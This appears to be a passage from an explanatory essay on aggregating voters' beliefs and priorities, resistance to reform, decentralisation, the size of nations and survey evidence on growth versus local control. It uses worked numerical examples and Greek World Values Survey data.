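Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, but voters often disagree about them. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could form its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. They proved that the group can do this only by taking its beliefs from a single member, whatever the others believe.

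*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) argues that the fault lies in the rule that society should always follow unanimous preferences. In its example, a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life can have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many goods and techniques and end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to traditions they love. Mongin calls this agreement for contradictory reasons spurious unanimity, and says that it gives an outside adviser no reason to build.

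Some numbers show how badly unanimity can mislead. Suppose two voters are considering a railway that will either transform their town or leave it much as it is. One wants it transformed and the other wants it left alone. Compared with having no railway, each gains 1 if the preferred result happens and loses 1.2 if the other one does. Each is 80% sure of getting the preferred result, so each expects:

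0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56

Both would vote for the railway. But only one of the two results can happen, and either way one voter gains 1 while the other loses 1.2. The total is −0.2 under any belief that they could share. (The total requires the two voters' points to be comparable. Mongin's argument doesn't, and he concludes only that the adviser has no reason to follow the unanimous view, not that the adviser should oppose it.)

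None of this entitles a government to overrule a unanimous vote. Mongin distinguishes whether a policy is good for people from whether citizens are entitled to decide on it, and he doesn't think conflicting reasons undermine that right. But he says spurious majorities are familiar in Western democracies. A majority for giving planning powers to local councils could easily be spurious if some supporters expect councils to approve more homes and others expect councils to refuse them.

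A narrower unanimity rule avoids the impossibility result. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society can then use weighted averages of people's utilities and of their beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) recommends averaging beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them, so that the group revises its beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives. In the railway example, either method puts the chance of transformation at 50% if the two voters have equal weight.

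Averaging beliefs can still lose information that people have. In a simplified version of an example from Mongin, an urn holds one white ball for every nine black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, then say how likely it is that they drew the same colour. Someone who has drawn white will say 10%, and someone who has drawn black will say 90%. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but both must have drawn white, so they certainly drew the same colour. An adviser who wants to know what a policy will do should therefore find out the reasons for people's expectations, as well as how confident they are.

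### Why GDP can use prices

GDP also adds up very different things, such as haircuts and steel, but it has market prices to use as weights. Benjamin and colleagues explain why this makes sense for a single consumer. Suppose a bus ticket costs twice as much as a loaf of bread. If one more ticket were worth three times as much to her as one more loaf, she would buy more tickets and less bread, and she would keep doing so until a ticket was worth only twice as much. The prices she pays therefore match her marginal utilities, up to a common multiplier:

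change in utility ∝ sum of (price of each good × change in the amount of it)

This holds for small changes, and for goods that she buys at least some of. Within those limits, a statistician who knows prices and quantities doesn't need to ask her about her preferences. Shoppers who face the same prices also have the same ratios, even if their tastes differ. Someone who loves bread buys more of it until the last loaf is worth no more to him, relative to a bus ticket, than it is to her.

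Nobody can adjust their local control or stability in this way. A town has one planning system and changes at one speed, so a resident can't buy a little more say or slightly slower change. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index*, point out that without markets there are no prices to use, and that different people may trade one aspect of life for another at different rates. House prices partly reflect what people will pay for quiet surroundings, but they also reflect schools, neighbours and the journey to work, and many people can't afford to move.

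Even for ordinary goods, prices match marginal utilities only within one person's life. A country's total output counts £1,000 equally whoever receives it. Suppose a policy gives £3,000 a year to someone on £80,000 and takes £1,000 from someone on £20,000. Total income rises by £2,000, but if the benefit of a pound is inversely proportional to income, the poorer person's welfare loss is about a third larger than the richer person's gain.

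GDP's inventors didn't intend it to settle such questions. It began as a measure of the scale of economic activity and only gradually became a stand-in for well-being, according to *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report for the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The report quotes Simon Kuznets, who helped develop national accounts and warned that we can scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its income.

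### The compensation test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others without comparing their welfare. A change passes their test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a trade deal is worth £300 million to exporters and their customers but costs the workers of one town £200 million. The winners could pay the workers £220 million, and both groups would be better off.

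The test is flawed because the deal passes whether or not the winners compensate the town. If they do, everyone gains and there is no need to compare people's welfare. Without compensation, the town loses £200 million, and anyone who still recommends the deal because it passes the test is treating a pound as equally valuable to both sides. Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid that sort of comparison.

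In defence, Hicks argued that gains and losses would probably even out over many policies, leaving almost everyone better off in the end. That seems plausible for people who gain from some decisions and lose from others, but not for people whose town loses its factory to one policy and its council's powers to the next.

The test also works poorly for control, because people can require much more to give something up than they could pay to get it. Suppose residents would want £10 million to give up a veto over a development but could raise only £4 million to buy one, and the development is worth £6 million to the builder. The builder couldn't compensate residents for losing a veto they already had, and residents without one couldn't compensate the builder for granting it. Both changes fail the test, so whichever arrangement already exists stays in place.

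### The case for growth as an overriding aim

The usefulness of income is a better argument for growth than the claim that GDP measures welfare. Income helps people pursue almost any other aim, including ones that compete with growth in the short run. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which wants governments to rely less on GDP, agrees that rising output has paid for schools, health systems and security, and has indirectly helped people to live longer. A richer country can also afford to compensate a town that a policy has harmed, though it may not choose to.

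Growth also compounds. Over a century, income per head ends up 2.7 times as high if it grows by 1% a year, and more than seven times as high if it grows by 2%. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen uses this to argue that societies should maximise sustainable growth as long as they respect basic human rights. His measure of growth is broader than GDP and includes leisure and the environment. He argues that over long periods the faster-growing society becomes so much richer that nearly everyone in it is better off, so weighing winners against losers matters much less.

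This is a strong argument for policies that permanently raise the growth rate, but many policies that governments call pro-growth raise output only once. A building programme that makes a region 1% richer may leave it still only 1% richer a century later, and Cowen's argument gives no special reason to put that gain ahead of everything else.

The argument also depends on how much we care about people who are not yet born, since they receive most of the benefits of compounding growth. A stability-first voter can accept Cowen's arithmetic and still object that future wealth doesn't compensate today's residents for losing a town they recognise. Cowen would answer that future people count just as much as present ones. That may be right, but it is a moral claim that neither GDP figures nor a vote among the living can establish.

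### Choosing the weights for a broader measure

An alternative to GDP is to publish several measures side by side. An expert group that the UN Secretary-General set up in May 2025 proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and air quality. None of them measures who makes decisions or how quickly a place is changing, so a country could improve on all 31 while local control and stability declined.

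The group acknowledges that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. A headline figure could, but someone would have to choose the weights, and the group compares several ways of doing so:

- Statistical methods derive weights from patterns in the data, such as which indicators tend to move together. The group warns that this hides value judgements without removing them.
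- Equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index uses, are simple and transparent but essentially arbitrary.
- Experts, officials or members of the public can discuss priorities and agree on weights. This makes the judgements explicit, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the questions.
- Researchers can estimate weights from people's own preferences, using their choices or their reported satisfaction with life. This is difficult to do well.

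In the three-group example, giving each objective a third of the weight does not help to choose between X, Y and Z, because all three score 5. Ranking one above another requires weighting some objectives more than others, and the voters disagree about those weights.

The group couldn't agree on a headline indicator. One option it describes adjusts a country's household income down if inequality is high and up if it is low, then makes deductions for poor results in areas such as health. The deductions would reflect people's preferences, but the group says researchers have so far estimated suitable weights for only some of these areas, such as life expectancy.

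Bizikova and Adhikari report that commentators disagree about the missing headline figure. Some think only another single number can compete with GDP, while others think a single number would defeat the purpose. Governments are also divided. In a summary published in September, the United Nations (2026) reported that some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and some wanted one composite index. Talks towards a General Assembly resolution resumed in November.

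Weights estimated from preferences are probably the best choice for someone who thinks a welfare index should reflect what people want. Choice experiments, covered below, have produced some. But even one person's correct weights have limits. Benjamin and colleagues show that if a person prefers balanced combinations to extremes, a fall in an index with fixed weights reliably means they are worse off, but a rise may not mean they are better off. Suppose someone has 5 points each of growth and local control and currently values a little more of either equally. A policy that gives her 11 points of growth and 0 of local control raises her average from 5 to 5.5, but she may hate having no say. This is one reason to change policy in small steps and ask people about their preferences again after each step.

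### Averaging voters' weights

A government could also ask voters for their weights and combine them into one set, which it then uses for many decisions. The obvious method is to take the arithmetic mean, which in the three-group example gives weights of 0.38 on growth, 0.345 on local control and 0.275 on stability. Scoring the policies with these weights produces the same totals as adding up the voters' scores, so Y wins again.

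Taking the arithmetic mean of voters' weights can disadvantage minorities. Feffer and colleagues (2023) found that, even with only two types of voter, it can produce rankings that the smaller group almost never agrees with. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a majority and a minority want exactly opposite things. The minority's weights cancel out only part of the majority's, so the majority gets its way every time.

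They propose the angular mean instead of the arithmetic mean. We can picture a voter's weights as an arrow in three dimensions, with one axis each for growth, local control and stability. Doubling all the weights lengthens the arrow without turning it, so the difference between two voters' priorities is the angle between their arrows. Once we make the arrows the same length, the arithmetic mean gives the direction with the smallest total squared straight-line distance to them, while the angular mean gives the direction with the smallest total squared angle.

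The angle also determines how often two voters agree, given one important assumption. Suppose we draw pairs of policies at random, and the difference between the two policies in a pair is equally likely to point in any direction. Then two voters rank the pair the same way with probability:

agreement = 1 − angle ÷ 180°

Voters with identical weights always agree, those at right angles agree half the time, and those with opposite weights never agree.

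Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this symmetry assumption, the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run. If a group makes up 40% of voters, the collective ranking matches that group's ranking on at least 40% of pairs. By the formula, the collective arrow must then be within 108° of the group's arrow. For a group with 60% of voters, the limit is 72°. They prove this by showing that if the collective arrow were further from any group's arrow than the group's share allows, another direction would have a smaller total squared angle.

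Suppose the electorate splits 60/40 and the two groups' weights are 170° apart:

| Method | Angle from majority | Angle from minority | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 19° | 151° | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 68° | 102° | 62% | 43% |

The angular mean is much fairer to the minority here. But two arrows can be more than 90° apart only if at least one voter gives some objective a negative weight, which means counting growth, local control or stability as a harm in itself, not just caring little about it. A few people do think this way. For example, someone who wants national rules to override local prejudice may see local control as a harm.

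If nobody uses negative weights, the choice of mean hardly matters. Even when two groups' arrows are 90° apart, as when 60% of voters care only about growth and 40% only about local control, the minority agrees with 69% of rankings under the arithmetic mean and 70% under the angular mean. However voters are split between two such groups, the two means are never more than about 4° apart. In the three-group example they are less than 1° apart, and Y wins under both.

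Baharav and colleagues found something similar in data on people's priorities in dilemmas about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donation. Voters' weights were on average between 21° and 62° apart, but the two means were within about 1° of each other. Large differences appeared only after the researchers reduced each dataset to the two features people disagreed about most. The arithmetic mean then gave some voters in the kidney data less than a third of the agreement they were due, although with 404 voters, each was due very little.

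The symmetry assumption is harder to accept for national policy. If differences between policies can point in any direction, one policy in many pairs will be better on nearly every objective, and voters with different priorities will agree on those pairs. Politicians rarely ask the public to vote on such pairs. X, Y and Z all sacrifice one objective for another, and both means rank them Y, X, Z, the reverse of how stability-first voters rank them. The formula predicts that these voters, a quarter of the electorate, would agree with just over 70% of rankings, but they agree with none of these. The angular mean stayed proportional in Baharav and colleagues' tests on items that broke the assumption, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this.

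## Theory: why people resist change and want decisions made nearby

People who care only about raising their income can still vote down a reform that would make most of them richer, and people with no attachment to their local council may still want it to have more power. Economists have built several models of how this happens, and in most of them voters would change sides if they had different information or lived somewhere else, even with the same values.

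### Not knowing who will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, argue that governments so often fail to adopt policies that economists think would raise incomes because people often can't tell beforehand whether they will gain. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, illustrates this with 100 voters and a reform that would raise the incomes of 51 by five zlotys each and lower the incomes of the other 49 by one zloty each, for a net gain of 206 zlotys. If all the voters knew how they would fare, the reform would pass 51 to 49.

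Now suppose that 49 of the winners know they will win. The other 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each of them expects:

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) ÷ 51 ≈ −0.76 zlotys

All 51 vote against the reform, and it fails. Nobody in the example is irrational, afraid of risk or wrong about the overall effects.

If a government imposes the same reform anyway, two of the doubters find that they have gained. Together with the 49 who always expected to gain, they form a majority for keeping it. Fernandez and Rodrik think this fits what happened in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's staunchest defender.

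Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that most voters would reject if they knew how it would affect them. In another of their examples, ten voters in 100 know they will gain 0.3 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain the same amount and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each expects a small gain of about 0.015, so all 100 vote yes. The 70 then find that they have lost and vote for repeal. Voters can correct this mistake because passing the reform reveals who gains from it. When they reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so they have no new reason to reconsider. Over time, this difference favours the status quo.

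Some unpopular reforms may survive even so. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, points out that reform draws people into the work that benefits from it, and that they then vote to keep it. For example, a worker two years from retirement might earn £20,000 a year. Under the reform, her old job would pay £17,000 and a new one £21,000, but switching would cost her £3,000. If she knew this in advance, she would oppose the reform, because over the two years she would earn £39,000 with it, after the cost of switching, and £40,000 without it. A year later, having already paid to switch, she would vote to keep it, because repeal would cut her pay by £1,000.

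Rodrik's reform easily passes the compensation test described above. The winners gain 255 zlotys and the losers lose 49, so the winners could afford to compensate them. But once the reform is in place, the 51 winners have the votes to keep it without paying anyone, so the doubters have no reason to believe a promise of compensation. Paying them before the vote would work better. If each of the 49 known winners paid one zloty, the other 51 voters would get about 0.96 each, which is more than their expected loss.

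If this is why people oppose a reform, telling them that they personally will gain should win them over. It would do much less to persuade a voter who puts stability first, because she may already know that she will be richer.

### Loss aversion and the cost of adjusting

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, makes the problem above worse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the idea famous in 1979. Only two of the 51 uncertain voters were going to gain from the reform, and at least nine would have to gain for them to support it. If they counted every loss double, at least 15 would have to gain.

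People usually judge losses against what they are used to, so their resistance to change can also protect a reform once they have adjusted to it. Someone who has settled into a better-paid job will count going back to the old one as a loss.

Adjustment costs are real costs, not a way of weighing outcomes. A change may force people to retrain, sell a house or find new customers. In Fernandez and Rodrik's full model, workers in a protected industry must pay for general training before they learn their own cost of switching. A small tariff cut leaves these workers worse off without making it worthwhile for any of them to leave, so the reform has to be fairly large before anyone responds. Fernandez and Rodrik add that this may not hold if people dislike risk, since a large reform also makes the future more uncertain. Savings make such risks easier to bear, which is relevant to the discussion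 of wealth and the Leave vote below.

Neither loss aversion nor adjustment costs are the same as valuing stability for its own sake. The difference is in what would change the voter's mind:

| Reason for opposing a change | What would win the voter over |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know whether she will gain | Learning that she will, or a payment before the vote |
| She gives losses extra weight | A guarantee that she won't end up below her present income |
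| Adjusting is expensive | Help with the costs, or more time |
| She values stability for itself | Slower change, or a large gain in something else she wants |

All four voters might oppose a reform and then vote to keep it, because repeal would be another change with its own risks and costs. A reform that becomes popular once adopted is therefore only weak evidence for Fernandez and Rodrik's explanation. Offering people different terms before the vote would be a better test.

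In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) objected to measuring social upheaval in purely economic terms. He thought it absurd to expect a community not to mind unemployment and the loss of its occupations just because the long-run economic effects might be negligible. This is close to saying that stability matters in itself, but Polanyi was writing about suffering. Some people prefer a familiar place even when change wouldn't make them suffer.

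### The speed of change

Polanyi's case for slowing enclosure rests on how fast people could adjust to it. Sheep farming put farm workers out of work, but the extra wool also created jobs in spinning and weaving. Displaced workers could get those jobs if the wool trade hired people as fast as farms let them go. Polanyi argued that the laws against enclosure achieved something by delaying it, although nineteenth-century historians had called them futile because enclosure went ahead anyway.

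This reply is good in principle, but it is hard to know how much the laws slowed change. Polanyi himself reports that landlords packed juries with their own servants, and that some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture.

The usual argument against slowing change is that delay hurts the people who would have gained from the change. Suppose a town's factories employ 1,000 people, cheaper imports could replace everything they make, and new employers can take on 100 workers a year. If the factories close at once, the workers together lose about 5,000 years of employment before they all find new jobs. Closing the factories steadily over ten years avoids this loss, but customers then pay extra for about 5,000 years of work in the old factories. Going slowly is better if a year without work costs a worker more than a year of one protected job costs the customers. The customers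 are easy to overlook because there are many of them and each pays only a little.

This calculation assumes that new employers hire at the same rate either way. If quick reform also brings new employers in sooner, delay does less good. Rodrik thinks the evidence from Eastern Europe after communism supports fast reform. In the first three years of transition, output fell by an average of 5.5% a year in Poland, which reformed quickly, and by 14.4% a year in Ukraine, which reformed much less. Hungary moved more gradually than Poland, but its unemployment rose nearly as high and its recovery was weaker.

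These countries differed in many other ways, and economists disagree about which of them reformed quickly. Rodrik lists Russia among the weak reformers, but Joseph Stiglitz, in a foreword to Polanyi's book, uses it as his main example of disastrous haste, since its economy shrank by almost half after a rushed attempt to create a free market. The comparison shows that slow reform doesn't reliably spare people hardship, but we can't use it to determine the best speed.

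Going slowly can also make compensation cheaper. Rodrik describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland in which a government has to pay state employees to leave but can't tell which of them would easily find other work. Suppose three workers would lose 1, 2 and 3 points by leaving. To persuade all three to go at once, the government must offer everyone 3 points, or 9 in total. If it offers 1 point this year, 2 next year and 3 the year after, it pays only 6, provided the most employable workers don't hold out for a later offer.

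According to CIPS, Polanyi also expected people hurt by rapid market change to seek protection together, in alliances that cross ideological lines and include workers, farmers, small businesses and sometimes large capitalists. If people opposed change only because of fixed values, there would be no reason for these alliances to form when change sped up.

### When regions want different things

Many people want local control because it gets them the policies they prefer. The economist Wallace Oates made this argument precise in 1972 with his decentralisation theorem. If a service in one region doesn't affect the others and central government can't provide it more cheaply, then letting each region choose its own level is at least as good as imposing one level everywhere, and better if regions want different amounts.

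For example, two regions of equal size want 2 and 8 units of a service, and each loses points equal to the squared distance from its ideal. The best uniform level is 5, which costs:

(5 − 2)² + (8 − 5)² = 18

If the regions wanted 4 and 6 instead, the loss from a uniform policy of 5 would be only 2 points. Central decisions can therefore work well in a country whose regions are much alike, but the loss from uniformity rises quickly as the regions diverge. In the first case, a uniform policy is worth having only if it brings more than 18 points of other gains.

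Such gains often come from spillovers, which are effects on people outside the region making the decision. Suppose the service is flood defence, and each unit one region builds is also worth 8 points to the other. Regions that decide separately still choose 2 and 8, because neither counts the benefit to its neighbour. At a uniform level of 9, they would lose 50 points in total from being 7 and 1 away from their ideals, but the eight extra units would be worth 64 points to the neighbours. Centralising would therefore gain 14 points overall. If each unit were worth only 4 points to the neighbour, the best uniform level would be 7, and the regions would do 10 points better in total by deciding separately.

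Oates's critics have also asked why a central government must treat every region alike. In the flood example, it could build 6 units in one region and 12 in the other, which would be better than either separate decisions or any uniform level. The case for local control then has to rest on the risk that officials in the capital don't know what each region needs, or that representatives of a bare majority of regions will spend most of the money on their own regions.

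In Oates's model, voters should want local control more when national policy is far from what people in their region want, and should lose interest if the national government starts to deliver the policy they want. A voter who values local control for itself would want the region to decide even if the national government promised exactly the policy the region would choose.

### Moving to a place that suits

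Local decisions help only if people who live near each other want similar things. If half of each region wants 2 units of a public service and the other half wants 8, there is no reason for the regions to provide different amounts. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) describes how like-minded communities could form. People compare towns' services and taxes, then move to the town that suits them. A family with children might choose a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer might choose one with a municipal course.

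Tiebout was responding to economists who had argued that people would understate how much they wanted a public service, hoping to enjoy it while others paid. In Tiebout's model, people can't avoid revealing what they want, because they have to choose a town to live in and each town has its own services and taxes.

Tiebout assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumes that they live on dividends, so they don't need to live near a job, and that no town's services affect its neighbours. He admitted that in reality moving is expensive and a town benefits when the one next door sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease. Boadway and Tremblay (2010), in *Reassessment of the Tiebout Model*, argue that some of the model's insights remain relevant but that it is far from compelling, either as a description or as a guide to designing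 a federation.

The biggest difficulty is that many people can't move. Someone who looks after a parent nearby or would lose a good job by leaving has to live with whatever the town decides. If Tiebout is right about why people care what towns do, those who find it hardest to leave should care most about having a say, a link that differences in values alone wouldn't produce.

Easier movement may strengthen the case for central government rather than local decisions, as it does in Bloch and Zenginobuz's model (*Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility*, 2015). In the model, towns that compete for residents provide fewer public services, while under central government people can move to the places that the national majority favours.

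Tiebout's towns also have an ideal size, and he expected a town that had reached it to keep newcomers out through zoning laws and agreements among estate agents. In his example, a town's beach is big enough for its 13,000 residents but not for twice as many. Others who want to live there must settle for the next best place. The residents who vote on zoning will notice a crowded beach, but the people they exclude have no vote there. A ban on new homes therefore has a spillover too, and a regional electorate that included the excluded people might decide differently.

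### The size of nations

In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) apply similar reasoning to whole countries. A large country can share the cost of government among more taxpayers, but its people will disagree more about what the government should do. In their model, democracy leads to secessions and usually to more countries than would be efficient.

A small example shows why. Suppose a country stretches along a 16-mile road, with its people spread evenly along it and the capital in the middle. Each person loses 1 point for every mile they live from the capital, because people further away also want policies that differ more from the government's. The government costs each taxpayer 3 points. If the country splits in half, each new country needs its own government, which costs 6 points per person, but nobody lives more than 4 miles from a capital.

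| | Average cost of distance | Cost of government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Two countries | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The average person is worse off after the split. But people in the outer 4 miles at each end are 4 miles closer to a capital and pay only 3 points more, so they gain. In all, 56% of people would vote to split. Those beside the old capital would lose 7 points each, but a majority vote doesn't measure how much each voter loses.

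The 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* adds that suitable redistribution could prevent an inefficient break-up. Here, a tax cut of just over 1 point for people who would gain from the split would be enough to keep the country together, if the others paid for it. Some federations protect small regions in other ways. Switzerland, for example, requires a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters to approve constitutional changes.

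The example also assumes that people who want similar policies live near each other. In practice, a new border often creates a new minority. The majority inside it may exclude or neglect that minority just as the old country did, in which case secession doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Free trade reduces the economic disadvantage of being a small country, because a country that can sell abroad doesn't need a large market at home. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, find that the economic benefits of a country's size depend on its openness to trade, and that the trade regime has influenced when new states form. So a promise of continued access to foreign markets should increase support for independence among people who worry about its economic cost. It would make little difference to those who want independence whatever the cost, or who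 oppose it out of loyalty to the larger country.

### Rodrik's trilemma

Open trade may make small countries more viable while leaving them less to decide. Rodrik, in *A New Trilemma Haunts the World Economy*, recalls arguing in 2000 that advanced globalisation, the nation-state and mass politics can't all coexist, so that societies would have to settle for two at most. Issues in Science and Technology's *Taming globalization* sets out the choices:

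- A country that keeps its sovereignty and its democracy will restrict trade and investment, because voters and firms will demand protection.
- One that keeps its sovereignty and is deeply integrated into the world economy must limit what democratic politics can change.
- Democracy and deep integration can go together only if countries hand some of their powers to an authority above them.

This means people can vote against a trade agreement even though they want both the income it would bring and the power to make their own laws. It also implies that demand for national control should grow as trade rules reach further into domestic policy, even if nobody's values change. Rodrik expected governments to reassert national sovereignty in the short term, though he thought the nation-state would eventually give way.

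The evidence supports only part of the argument. *The Political-Economy Trilemma* scores 139 countries on all three goals between 1975 and 2016. If countries have to choose, high scores on some goals should go with low scores on others. This pattern holds across all three goals in developing countries, but only between globalisation and sovereignty in industrialised countries. Even the result for developing countries shows only that countries tend not to combine all three goals, not that they can't.

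Kemal Dervis (2017), a former Turkish economy minister, objects that the trilemma is less binding once we count governments above and below the nation. A country might accept shared rules on product safety while giving its cities more power over housing and transport. That could satisfy people who want more say over their neighbourhood, but not those who think the nation should make its own rules.

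## Opinion surveys: stated priorities and attitudes to nearby building

If people's priorities depend on their circumstances, what they say they want should differ between places and change over time. The World Values Survey, a research project that began in 1981 and now covers dozens of countries, gives some idea of whether it does. Its interviewers read out four aims that a country might have for the next ten years, and ask people which matters most to them and which comes second:

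- a high level of economic growth
- strong defence forces
- people having more say about how things are done at their jobs and in their communities
- more attractive cities and countryside

None of the four aims is stability. The third is closest to local control, but it also covers workplaces, so a trade unionist and someone campaigning against a new road could both choose it.

### Growth and having more say

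The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024. The Greek results, in diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025), come from interviews with 1,200 adults in March and April 2025, and diaNEOsis, a non-profit research organisation, compares them with results from 2017:

| Aim | First choice, 2017 | First choice, 2025 | First or second, 2017 | First or second, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 62% | 47% | 84% | 76% |
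| More say | 17% | 26% | 44% | 53% |
| Strong defence | 11% | 19% | 37% | 42% |
| Attractive cities and countryside | 9% | 6% | 31% | 26% |

Growth is still the most common first choice, but by a much smaller margin than in 2017. Greece was still in a long economic crisis then, so growth may have been more urgent. But in answer to another question, 77% put fighting price rises among their top two issues, up from 68% in 2017. Like the British voters described earlier, many Greeks seem to treat the cost of living and growth as separate problems.

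Adding first and second choices together gives a picture of which groups want what:

| Group (Greece, 2025) | Growth | More say | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 69% | 67% | 36% |
| Aged 35–44 | 75% | 58% | 34% |
| Aged 65 and over | 76% | 44% | 50% |
| Lower education | 75% | 48% | 47% |
| Middle education | 76% | 56% | 43% |
| Higher education | 80% | 55% | 34% |
| Left | 79% | 68% | 28% |
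| Right | 75% | 44% | 56% |

These groups hardly differ over growth. The figure for the youngest is a little lower, but only about 100 people in the sample were that young. The groups differ over what should come with growth. Younger and left-wing people usually choose giving people more say, while older and right-wing people more often choose defence. diaNEOsis did not publish a split by income, and education is a poor substitute, but the results by education give no sign that better-off Greeks care less about growth.

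On the left, 44% of people put growth first, compared with 50% on the right, but people on the left were much more likely to put it second. First choices alone would therefore have given a misleading impression of disagreement about growth.

The order of the regions also reverses when second choices are included. In Northern Greece, only 21% put having more say first, against 31% in Attica, the region around Athens. With second choices included, the figures are 63% in Northern Greece and 52% in Attica. Thessaloniki, the largest city in the north, is at 62%. According to diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026), these two northern areas are also where people feel most excluded from politics. Across Greece, 59% said the political system gives people like them little or no say in what the government does, and the figure was more than ten points higher in the north. So people may want more say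 partly because they have less of it, rather than because they value it more. But two areas are not much evidence, and the question about exclusion was about national government, not workplaces or communities.

Averages also hide disagreement within groups. Older Greeks were far less likely than the youngest to choose having more say, yet 44% of them did, and a third of the youngest did not. If we pick one person at random from each of these two age groups, there is nearly an even chance that both gave the same answer on this aim, and about a one in seven chance that only the older person chose it. The choice experiments covered below measure this disagreement more directly.

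### Inglehart's theory

Questions like this one come from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In the 1970s he began to argue that rich countries were moving from materialist priorities, such as prices and security, to post-materialist ones, such as participation and the environment. He argued that people give most importance to whatever is scarce and tend to keep the priorities they form when young. A generation that grows up in comfort should therefore care less about growth and more about having a say than its parents did, and should still do so in middle age.

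The age differences in Greece partly fit the theory. Younger people care more about having a say and less about defence, which Inglehart counted as materialist, but most age groups give growth about the same priority. A single survey also can't show whether age differences come from generation or stage of life. A 20-year-old may want more say because she rents her home and has a junior job, and lose interest once she owns a house and runs a department.

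Too few Greeks reached adulthood or died in the eight years after 2017 for generational change to explain the 15-point fall in the share putting growth first. Most of the fall must come from people changing their minds or from differences between the two samples. The share choosing defence also rose almost as much as the share choosing more say, so Greeks did not simply become more post-materialist.

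Comparisons between countries raise a similar problem. The most recent figures for many countries are from the seventh wave. The World Values Survey (2024) published the American answers, and the World Values Survey (2023) those for Germany, China, Chile, Ecuador and Cyprus:

| Country | Year | Put growth first |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 2018 | 60% |
| Cyprus | 2019 | 50% |
| Chile | 2018 | 50% |
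| United States | 2017 | 41% |
| China | 2018 | 31% |
| Germany | 2017–18 | 30% |

Scarcity could explain why Ecuadorians chose growth twice as often as Germans, but not why Chinese people chose it less often than Americans, who were several times richer. It could explain both only if what matters is how fast incomes are rising rather than how high they are. China's economy was growing quickly in 2018, and people may not ask for something they are already getting. These are raw counts, not corrected for over-represented groups, so small gaps mean little. The American figures also include no answers for attractive cities and countryside, so Americans may have had only three aims to choose from. After growth, 35% of them chose defence and 24% chose having more say.

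### What a ranking leaves out

Critics of Inglehart's method object that it makes people rank aims they may value almost equally. With the weights used earlier, someone who puts 0.34 on growth and 0.33 on each of two other aims gives the same first choice as someone who puts 0.8 on growth and 0.1 on each of the others. A large majority of a country could therefore rank growth first even if hardly any of them would give up much to get it.

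Letting people rate each aim separately avoids this problem, but most people then call nearly everything important, as they did in Lesh and Turner's survey.

A ranking also depends on which options researchers list, as Holland says of every method in which they set the choices. In Greece, attractive cities and countryside came last among the four aims. Yet when diaNEOsis asked the same people to choose between the environment and growth, 57% said protecting the environment should come first, even if it slowed growth or led to job losses. Someone can care about pollution and climate change without caring much about attractive streets. A reader who saw only the first question would conclude that Greeks put growth far ahead of their surroundings.

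Small changes in wording also matter, and in a ranking they affect every item. In another of Inglehart's questions, people choose between keeping order, fighting price rises, protecting free speech and giving people more influence over government decisions. In 2017, the Greek version of the last option was about giving more weight to the people, but in 2025 it was about giving them more rights to take part. The share choosing it first rose from 18% to 33%, while the share choosing order first fell from 39% to 18%. Some of this change is probably real, since having more say also gained support on the other question. But if the new wording attracted people, it must have drawn them from the other options, so it may also explain part of the fall in support for order.

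### Attitudes to change

On a separate question about how society should change, 55% of Greek respondents in 2025 agreed that it should improve gradually through reforms, 25% wanted revolutionary action and 18% wanted to defend it against "all subversive forces". Support for gradual reform had fallen by about 8 points since 2017, and support for revolutionary action had risen by about 8. More in Common found a similar move away from gradual change in Britain between 2024 and 2026.

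Neither result measures whether people think life around them is changing too fast. A shopkeeper who dislikes how quickly tourism has transformed her island could choose any of the three Greek answers. She might want reforms to limit holiday lets, blame outsiders for the change, or think only a revolution would stop the developers. To find out how much people value stability, pollsters would have to ask about the speed of particular changes and what people would give up to slow them.

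### Helping poorer regions at the expense of growth

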